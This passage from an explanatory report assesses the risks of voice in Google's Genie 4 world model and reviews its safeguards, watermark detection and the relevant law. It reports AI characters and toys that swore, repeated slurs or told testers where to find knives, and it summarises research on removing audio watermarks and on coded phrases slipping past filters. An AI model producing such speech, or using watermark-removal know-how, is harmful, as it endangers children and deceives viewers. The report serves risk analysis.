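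The boy died in February 2024, four months before Character.AI introduced two-way voice calls. If the allegations are right, text was enough to create a dangerous attachment. A voice might make such an attachment stronger or quicker to form, but neither the lawsuit nor the trial by Fang and colleagues establishes this.

Genie 4 makes a poor companion because its sessions are short and users cannot return to a world. If a lonely user wanted to talk to the same shopkeeper every evening, a developer could start each session with the same reference image and a written summary of earlier conversations. The shopkeeper would then look familiar and seem to remember the user, but his voice could differ every night because the developer can't give Genie 4 a recording of it.

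Price is another obstacle. At Genie 4's listed price, five minutes of use a day for four weeks, about the average in the trial, would cost a developer $847 per user. A voice chatbot without a generated world is far cheaper and can talk for an hour without a break, so developers of companion apps have little reason to choose Genie 4 for now.

The world around a character might still lead users to reveal more. Lavan and colleagues warn that people may share too much with humanlike agents because they wrongly attribute emotions and empathy to them. A user might tell a simulated doctor in a quiet consulting room things that they wouldn't type into an empty text box. The setting could plausibly have this effect, but the studies described here did not test it.

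### Persuasion

Conversational AI can change people's opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation.

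All the conversations were in text and lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers found them 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message from the same model. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that additional training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models tended to make the most factual claims, but they were also less accurate.

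Genie 4 is at a disadvantage if the number of claims is what matters. At 2.5 words a second, a character talking nonstop for two minutes would say 300 words. Many adults read faster than that, and the character would have even less time to talk if the user typed questions. A nine-minute conversation would take five sessions and cost about $54.

Voice could also make messages more persuasive in other ways, for instance if people trust a speaker more than a written message. In the experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners rated each voice from 0 to 100. On average, they rated generic AI voices 58 for trustworthiness and human voices 54. The gap was larger for dominance, at 58 to 40. Voice clones also sounded more dominant than human voices, but not reliably more trustworthy.

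These ratings do not show that a voice can change someone's opinion. The listeners heard neutral sentences about rainbows and knew nothing else about the speakers. A dominant voice might persuade some people and annoy others.

An interactive world can also support an argument with scenes that a chatbot can only describe. For example, a campaign group opposing a planned dam could let voters walk through a flooded village while an elderly resident tells them what she has lost. Everything in the scene would be invented, but voters might remember it as evidence. In the study by Wittenberg and colleagues, video changed attitudes only slightly more than text did, which gives some reason to doubt that such scenes would be much more persuasive. However, participants watched those clips passively, and walking through a scene may have a stronger effect.

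The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if a Gemini model writes a Genie 4 character's lines and has instructions to persuade, the words can probably change some people's minds. It is unknown whether a voice and a generated world would make the same words more persuasive. A direct test would give the same arguments to one group as text, to another as speech and to a third through a character in a generated world, then compare the groups' opinions.

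### Abusive and frightening speech

In a conventional game, somebody writes and records every line before release, so the studio can remove an offensive joke and a parent can look up the age rating. A Genie 4 character can respond to an event that the user has just invented, using a line that no reviewer has heard.

A company that generates finished clips can check each one before the user hears it. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, a user describes repeated attempts to generate a harmless historical scene with Google's Veo. Veo returned no video, and the error message cited a problem with the audio, with safety filters as a possible cause. The check may have been wrong, but nobody heard anything offensive. In a live world, the user may already have heard most of a sentence before a filter can check all of it.

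Talking characters have already said things their developers did not want. In May 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its game Fortnite as a character players could talk to. One of Google's Gemini models produced his replies, and a model from ElevenLabs turned them into speech in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's permission. Players soon shared recordings in which Vader swore and repeated a slur. Epic said it fixed the problem within half an hour.

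That system produced text first, so Epic could have software check the words before Vader spoke. The system still failed on the first day. If Genie 4 generates some speech without a written script, there will be no text to check. However, many of the Fortnite players were trying to make Vader swear. Their success shows that the safeguards were weak, but not how often a child who asked an innocent question would have heard abuse.

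Tests of talking toys are closer to that situation. For its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, talked with several AI toys. Kumma, a teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, told the testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI then suspended the toy's developer. The testers were adults who set out to find problems, so these results also don't show how often harm occurs. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken over longer conversations, lasting from ten minutes to an hour. Genie 4's two-minute limit would prevent conversations that long.

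Even a low rate of abusive speech could matter across many sessions. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains an abusive line that the user did not ask for. A developer who runs 1,000 sessions a day would average one such session every ten days. A thousand developers of that size would have 100 a day. The real rate for Genie 4 is unknown, because Google DeepMind does not publish the results of its safety evaluations.

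Some voices are harmful only because of who hears them and when. A scream from a dark cupboard suits an adult's horror game but could give a six-year-old nightmares. Genie 4 adds sound even when the prompt doesn't mention any, so a parent who types "an old house at night" may get unexpected whispering. A child can look away from a frightening picture more easily than they can stop hearing a voice, particularly through headphones.

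Google limits this risk by restricting Project Genie to adults, and its help page mentions precautions to protect minors. The age limit applies to the account holder, who could still let a child play. Children could also come across Genie 4 in another company's product, since Google offers the model to developers.

Users can also abuse generated characters. Lavan and colleagues cite research on users who sexually harass voice assistants that have feminine personas. As far as anyone knows, a generated character cannot be hurt in the way a person can, but a user could practise humiliating someone who looks and sounds real. The studies of voice realism don't show whether this makes people behave worse towards others.

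### Which risks does an interactive world increase most?

The table ranks the four risks by the strength of the evidence and by how much Genie 4 adds to existing tools, with 1 as the highest rank. The order differs between the two rankings. Both are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Risk | Strength of evidence | Added by Genie 4 | Main reason for the second rank |
|---|---|---|---|
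| Impersonation and fabricated events | 1 | 2 | Longer continuous footage, but no advantage for fake calls |
| Persuasion | 2 | 3 | Characters can show invented scenes, but sessions are short |
| Abusive or frightening speech | 3 | 1 | Characters respond to events that nobody could review |
| Emotional reliance | 4 | 4 | Characters disappear after two minutes |

The evidence is strongest for impersonation because it includes both controlled experiments and real crimes. Listeners struggle to recognise cloned voices, and criminals have used fake voices to steal money and mislead voters. Very large randomised experiments have tested persuasion, but they used text instead of voice. For abusive speech, the Vader and Kumma incidents show that live characters can say harmful things, but not how often they do. Emotional reliance may lead to the most serious harm, but the randomised trial found little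 difference between voice and text, and the lawsuits against Character.AI ended without a finding about the cause.

Abusive speech comes first in the other ranking because of what is new in Genie 4. A voice chatbot can also produce cruel speech without warning, but in Genie 4 the words come from a person on the screen, in a scene that can turn threatening at the same moment. Persuasion ranks above emotional reliance because one short session could change somebody's opinion, while reliance usually develops over weeks.

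Two changes to the product would alter this ranking of harms. Microphone input and faster replies would make Genie 4 more useful for fake video calls. Hour-long sessions and characters whose voices stayed the same from day to day would make it a much better companion, which could move emotional reliance from last place to first.

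## What safeguards apply to the voices, and how well do they work?

Google's main published safeguard for Genie 4's voices is SynthID, an inaudible watermark that lets a detector recognise the sound as AI-generated. The watermark helps people check a suspicious recording, but it doesn't stop a character from saying something harmful. Preventing that depends on Google's usage rules and on filters that the company has hardly described.

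### What Google has stated

Google DeepMind promises to put SynthID watermarks in all video and audio from Genie 4. 凤凰网 reports that this includes developers' sessions, and overfeed.news reports that it includes Project Genie, the other way to use the model. DeepMind also ran internal safety evaluations and gave the model to trusted testers before wider release. It calls its guardrails strict and consistent with its policies for other models, but doesn't list the individual filters.

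Google restricts Project Genie to adults. On its help page, it also mentions precautions for uploaded photos of people and warns that the app may refuse some requests. The page describes Genie 3, which is silent, and doesn't mention voices. Users can report legal problems or flag offensive outputs, but they can only flag a clip in an existing project, after someone has already heard it.

In its FAQ for the site that hosts Project Genie, Google says that trained reviewers examine users' interactions, which it keeps for up to 18 months, and that repeated violations can lead to suspension. Users who turn off their history also opt out of this human review, so the review is a weak defence against a careful abuser unless Google runs separate checks for abuse.

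Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, bans content that facilitates terrorism, self-harm or non-consensual intimate imagery, among other things. It also bans deceptively impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure. A parody video of a politician could therefore comply if it were labelled, but not if it were presented as a leaked recording. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations.

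Google's terms forbid developers from using the Gemini API in services that under-18s are likely to use. This narrows the gap left by Project Genie's age limit if developers comply.

Google has published more specific limits on voices and likenesses for other products. Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say in an existing video, but Google DeepMind was restricting this ability while it worked out how to offer it safely, according to its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*. For Veo, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* list a "Celebrity" filter that rejects requests for photorealistic depictions of prominent people. A Genie 4 user could get much the same result as the restricted Omni feature by uploading a politician's photo and typing a line for him to speak. Google has not stated whether either restriction applies to Genie 4.

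A model card could show how well the safeguards work, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of these documents, listed none for any Genie model in late November 2026, after Genie 4's public release. It listed cards for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Google's speech models. For Veo 3, Google at least described its testing methods. A group outside the development team ran evaluations on data that the developers could not use, and internal specialists and recruited participants tried to make the model misbehave. Google may have tested Genie 4 the same way, but it has not published the methods or results.

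### How an audio watermark works

A watermark is a pattern in the sound that is too faint for people to hear but that a detector can find. Designers hide it using masking, the ear's tendency to miss a quiet sound close to a louder one in time and frequency. A shout can therefore hide a stronger watermark than a whisper.

In a simple version, the system has a secret pattern p of +1s and −1s, one for each audio sample. Suppose the samples typically vary by about 1,000 units. The system adds 10 units wherever the pattern has +1 and subtracts 10 wherever it has −1, a change 40 decibels quieter than the sound itself. The detector, which knows the pattern, multiplies every sample y by its entry in the pattern and averages the results:

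score = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ · pᵢ

In unmarked sound, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. In marked sound, each sample contributes an extra 10 × p × p = 10, so the score is close to 10. The sound also adds random variation of about 1,000 / √N. For one second at 24,000 samples a second, this variation is 6.5, so a score of 10 is hard to distinguish from it. After ten seconds, the variation falls to 2.0, and a score of 10 is almost five times as large.

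The detector reports a watermark when a clip scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, in which unmarked clips exceed it by chance, but increases missed detections, in which marked clips fall short. The table shows both rates for the simple system, with the threshold in multiples of the random variation.

| Clip length | Threshold | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
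| 1 second | 2 | 2.3% | 67% |
| 1 second | 3 | 0.1% | 93% |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Modern detectors do much better than this on short clips, but they still do better on longer ones. A single generated word inserted into a real speech gives a detector far less generated audio to analyze than a fully generated speech.

Newer systems use two neural networks, one to add the watermark and one to find it. Developers train them together and distort the sound in between, for example by compressing it, so that the networks learn watermarks that survive such changes. AudioSeal, an open system that Meta researchers published in 2024, also estimates which parts of a recording contain the watermark.

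Google DeepMind introduced SynthID for audio in 2023, in its music generator Lyria. The company said that SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, adds the watermark there, and converts the result back into a wave. It also said that the watermark survived added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. The company has not said whether Genie 4 uses the same method. A live model has to mark each piece of sound before playing it, when later sound has not yet been generated, so it could not use a method that needs the complete recording.

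The public can use some of Google's detection tools. In December 2025, Google began letting Gemini app users upload a video of up to 90 seconds and ask whether Google's AI had made it. The app checks picture and sound separately and reports which segments contain a watermark. This matters when a video mixes sources. If an editor adds crowd noise from Genie 4 to an interview, a detector could correctly find SynthID in the soundtrack even though every word of the interview is real.

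### What a positive result means

The share of flagged clips that really are synthetic depends on how common synthetic clips are to begin with. Let b be the share of clips that carry the watermark, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of unmarked clips that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged clips that are marked = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

Google has not published SynthID's detection rates for Genie 4, so this example uses invented ones. A news agency checks 100,000 clips, of which 1,000 contain watermarked speech and the rest are real recordings. If the detector catches 90% of the marked clips and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones, it would flag 900 marked clips and 990 real ones, so only 48% of the flagged clips would be synthetic.

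| Share of clips that are marked | False-alarm rate | Flagged clips that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 20% | 1% | 96% |

A news agency that checks everything it receives needs a very low false-alarm rate. If it checks only clips its editors already suspect, as in the last row, the same detector is much more useful.

Genie 4 marks both picture and sound, so an agency could also require detecting both watermarks before calling a video synthetic. If detection errors for the two watermarks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01% and the detection rate from 90% to 81%. With 1% of clips marked, almost 99% of flagged clips would then be synthetic. This doesn't help with a voice recording separated from its video.

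A SynthID watermark can provide evidence that Google's AI made a recording, but its absence does not show that the recording is real. If 4,000 of the agency's unmarked clips came from voice generators that don't use SynthID, about 4,060 synthetic clips would pass unflagged, and only 100 of those would be detection failures.

### How well audio watermarks survive

Independent researchers have found that audio watermarks are less robust than their developers' tests suggest. In *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues reproduced nine watermarking systems from public code and tested them against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings. The distortions included ordinary signal processing, playback through the air and processing by AI models. None of the systems survived every distortion.

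In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025), O'Reilly and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about speech. They showed that someone who didn't know the watermarking method could remove leading watermarks with little loss of sound quality. They attribute this to adding the mark after generation, as a faint change to a finished recording. In principle, a developer could build the mark into generation instead, so that it affects larger features of the speech, but this is harder to do without making the speech worse.

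Neither study tested SynthID. Wen and colleagues relied on public code, and none was available for SynthID's audio watermark. Their results don't show that SynthID fails, but they are a reason to doubt any claim of robustness that outsiders cannot check. Keeping the method secret may make SynthID harder to attack, but people who depend on it must then trust Google's own tests.

A watermark is still useful even if a determined attacker can defeat it, because most people who share a video don't try to remove it and a platform could label their uploads automatically. Watermarks are weakest against the people who prepare a fraud or a political fake most carefully.

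### Filtering a sentence before it ends

Google Cloud can withhold a finished Veo clip that fails a safety check, but Genie 4's speech reaches the user while the model is still generating the rest of the sentence. The meaning of a sentence often depends on its last words. Suppose a generated senator says, "I took the money straight to the police." The first four words, which take 1.6 seconds at 2.5 words a second, sound like a confession, and a filter that acts on them blocks a harmless sentence. But if the senator says, "I voted against the bill because they paid me," the first six words are harmless, and only the last three make the sentence a confession of bribery.

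One solution is to delay playback until the filter has processed the complete sentence. The second sentence lasts 3.6 seconds, so the sound would lag by at least that long. Genie 4 delivers speech, footsteps and wind as one soundtrack, so all of them would be delayed, and the picture would also have to be delayed to keep the lips in sync. The reported keyboard delay would rise from at most half a second to around four seconds, which would make the world nearly impossible to steer.

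The alternative is to play the speech immediately and cut it off when the filter detects a problem. Suppose software takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a word, 0.1 to judge the sentence and 0.05 to stop playback. The user hears another 1.4 words in that time. The harmful part of the senator's confession comes at the end, so the user hears all of it before playback stops.

Speech recognition adds uncertainty. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live, which Google released in August 2026, produces interim and final transcripts of live speech. An interim transcript might contain "I can pay you" where the final one has "I can't pay you". A filter that acts on interim transcripts is therefore faster but less reliable than one that waits for the final version. Google has not said that it uses this system to monitor Genie 4.

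A developer could place a check at three points, and each covers different problems.

| What the filter checks | Earliest point at which it can act | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt, photo or typed instruction | Before Genie 4 generates the scene or change | Named people, requested lines, recognisable faces | Harmful lines that the user did not ask for |
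| The words the guiding agent plans | Before the character starts speaking | The meaning of the complete sentence | Speech that Genie 4 composes itself, tone, and whose voice it resembles |
| The generated sound | While the character speaks, unless playback waits | Words, tone and voice | Meaning that becomes clear only later, and words the recogniser mishears |

Checking the prompt adds the least noticeable delay. Typed changes already take one to two seconds, according to 凤凰网, so users might not notice another tenth of a second. Checking planned words is the best compromise for replies to the user, but it works only if the guiding agent writes those replies out in full, which Google has not confirmed. Only checking the sound covers every voice in the generated world, including unplanned speech from bystanders.

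Google's help page lists inputs that violate the usage policy among the reasons a world may fail to generate, which is some evidence that Google checks inputs. It is unknown whether Google also checks the planned words or the sound.

An impersonation filter could compare each character's voice with recordings of protected people. Suppose it protects 1,000 politicians and has a 0.01% chance of wrongly matching a voice with each of them. If the errors are independent, an ordinary character has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of matching somebody on the list. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes but miss more real imitations. Checking an uploaded photo is easier because the filter can finish before the session starts.

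Even rare filter mistakes add up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks one harmless sentence in 1,000, and the characters speak 30 sentences in a session, it will interrupt about 3% of sessions. A game developer might find that rate unacceptable, while a company making products for schools might accept a much higher one.

Using all three checks is safer than relying on one, but the benefit is easy to overestimate because their errors overlap. If the checks missed 20%, 30% and 50% of harmful lines and their errors were independent, only 3% would get through all three. With overlapping errors, the share would be higher. For example, a user who accuses the senator through a private joke or a coded phrase may get past all three checks because none of them recognizes the accusation.

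Developers reach Genie 4 through Google's Interactions API, which stores requests by default, according to Google's release notes. If the stored requests include the typed instructions, investigators could use them after the filters fail to check whether a user asked for the confession or the model generated it without being asked. SynthID alone can't show this, because Google describes it as a way to identify AI-generated content, not its author.

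### The EU's transparency duties

If a subscriber uploads a photo of a living senator, generates a video in which he says he was paid to vote against a bill, and posts it online without a label, different laws apply to Google, which supplied the model, and to the subscriber, who published the video.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July, extended the deadline to 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August. Google announced Genie 4 in October, so the extension would cover it only if it counted as part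 of an older system such as Project Genie. Both dates have passed, so Google must now comply in either case.

SynthID is an obvious way to comply, and it is present in the senator's video whether or not the subscriber adds a label. It is less clear whether SynthID meets the whole standard. Regulators would need test results to judge its robustness, and a watermark that only Google's detector can read would not be very interoperable.

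The Act separately requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system, to disclose deepfakes. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The senator's face is enough to meet this definition, even if the voice is wrong. If a work is evidently satirical or fictional, deployers must still disclose the deepfake, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

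However, the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities as deployers. A campaign consultant who posted the video would have to label it, but a private subscriber who posted it as a prank probably would not. Breaking either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

Whether the Act applies also depends on where people can use the model and see the video. In September 2026, Google's list of countries for Project Genie included no EU member state. According to the later help page, Google offers the app wherever its AI Ultra plan is available. The Act can apply to providers outside the EU when people use a system's output in the EU, so leaving EU countries off the list wouldn't necessarily exempt Google.

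### US law on copied voices

No general US federal statute gives people control over digital copies of their voices, but federal law covers particular uses. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts automated calls. If the subscriber played the senator's fake confession in calls to thousands of mobile phones without the recipients' consent, the calls would probably break that law, but posting the same recording online would not.

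The NO FAKES Act would go much further, but it is still a bill, which members of both chambers of Congress reintroduced in April 2025. It would give everyone a right to authorise digital replicas of their own voice and likeness, and require online services to remove unauthorised replicas after a valid notice. It has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. If it passed, the senator could demand the removal of a fake that viewers would take for a real recording, but the exceptions might protect an obvious joke.

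State statutes already protect voices, though their scope differs. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound, real or simulated, that listeners can readily identify with a particular person. Anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public can be liable, except for uses the First Amendment protects. If Tennessee law applied, the senator could rely on the copied face as well as the voice, which would help him if Genie 4 gave him a stranger's voice.

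The Act also covers technology whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Genie 4 is a general simulator, so this provision fits it poorly compared with a service that sells clones of named singers.

California's main right-of-publicity statute protects voices against unauthorised use in products and advertising. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that the statute covered only a person's actual voice. But it allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue under state common law over an advertisement that used a soundalike. The senator's case is different because the subscriber isn't selling anything. The precedent would be more useful to him if a company had its Genie 4 characters recommend a product in his voice.

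Election laws depend on timing and intent. Texas makes it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The fake confession could qualify if the senator were running for office and the video appeared three weeks before the vote, but not if it appeared a year earlier.

Such laws must also comply with the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech. In 2024, California passed a law restricting deceptive election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025. A law that covers political parody is therefore vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge even when the imitation is very realistic.

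The senator may do better with defamation law. As a public official, he would have to prove that the subscriber published a damaging false statement of fact, either knowing it was false or recklessly ignoring the possibility that it was. The typed instruction would be strong evidence, because it would show that the subscriber invented the confession. A clear parody would be safe, since no reasonable viewer would take it as fact.

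California's AI Transparency Act, whose start date the legislature moved to 2 August 2026, also covers the marking of AI-generated content. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. Google has not said how many people use Genie 4, and an expensive subscription with short sessions may not attract a million. If the act applies, it requires Google to make the senator's video detectable as AI-generated, but it doesn't require the subscriber to tell viewers that the confession is fake.
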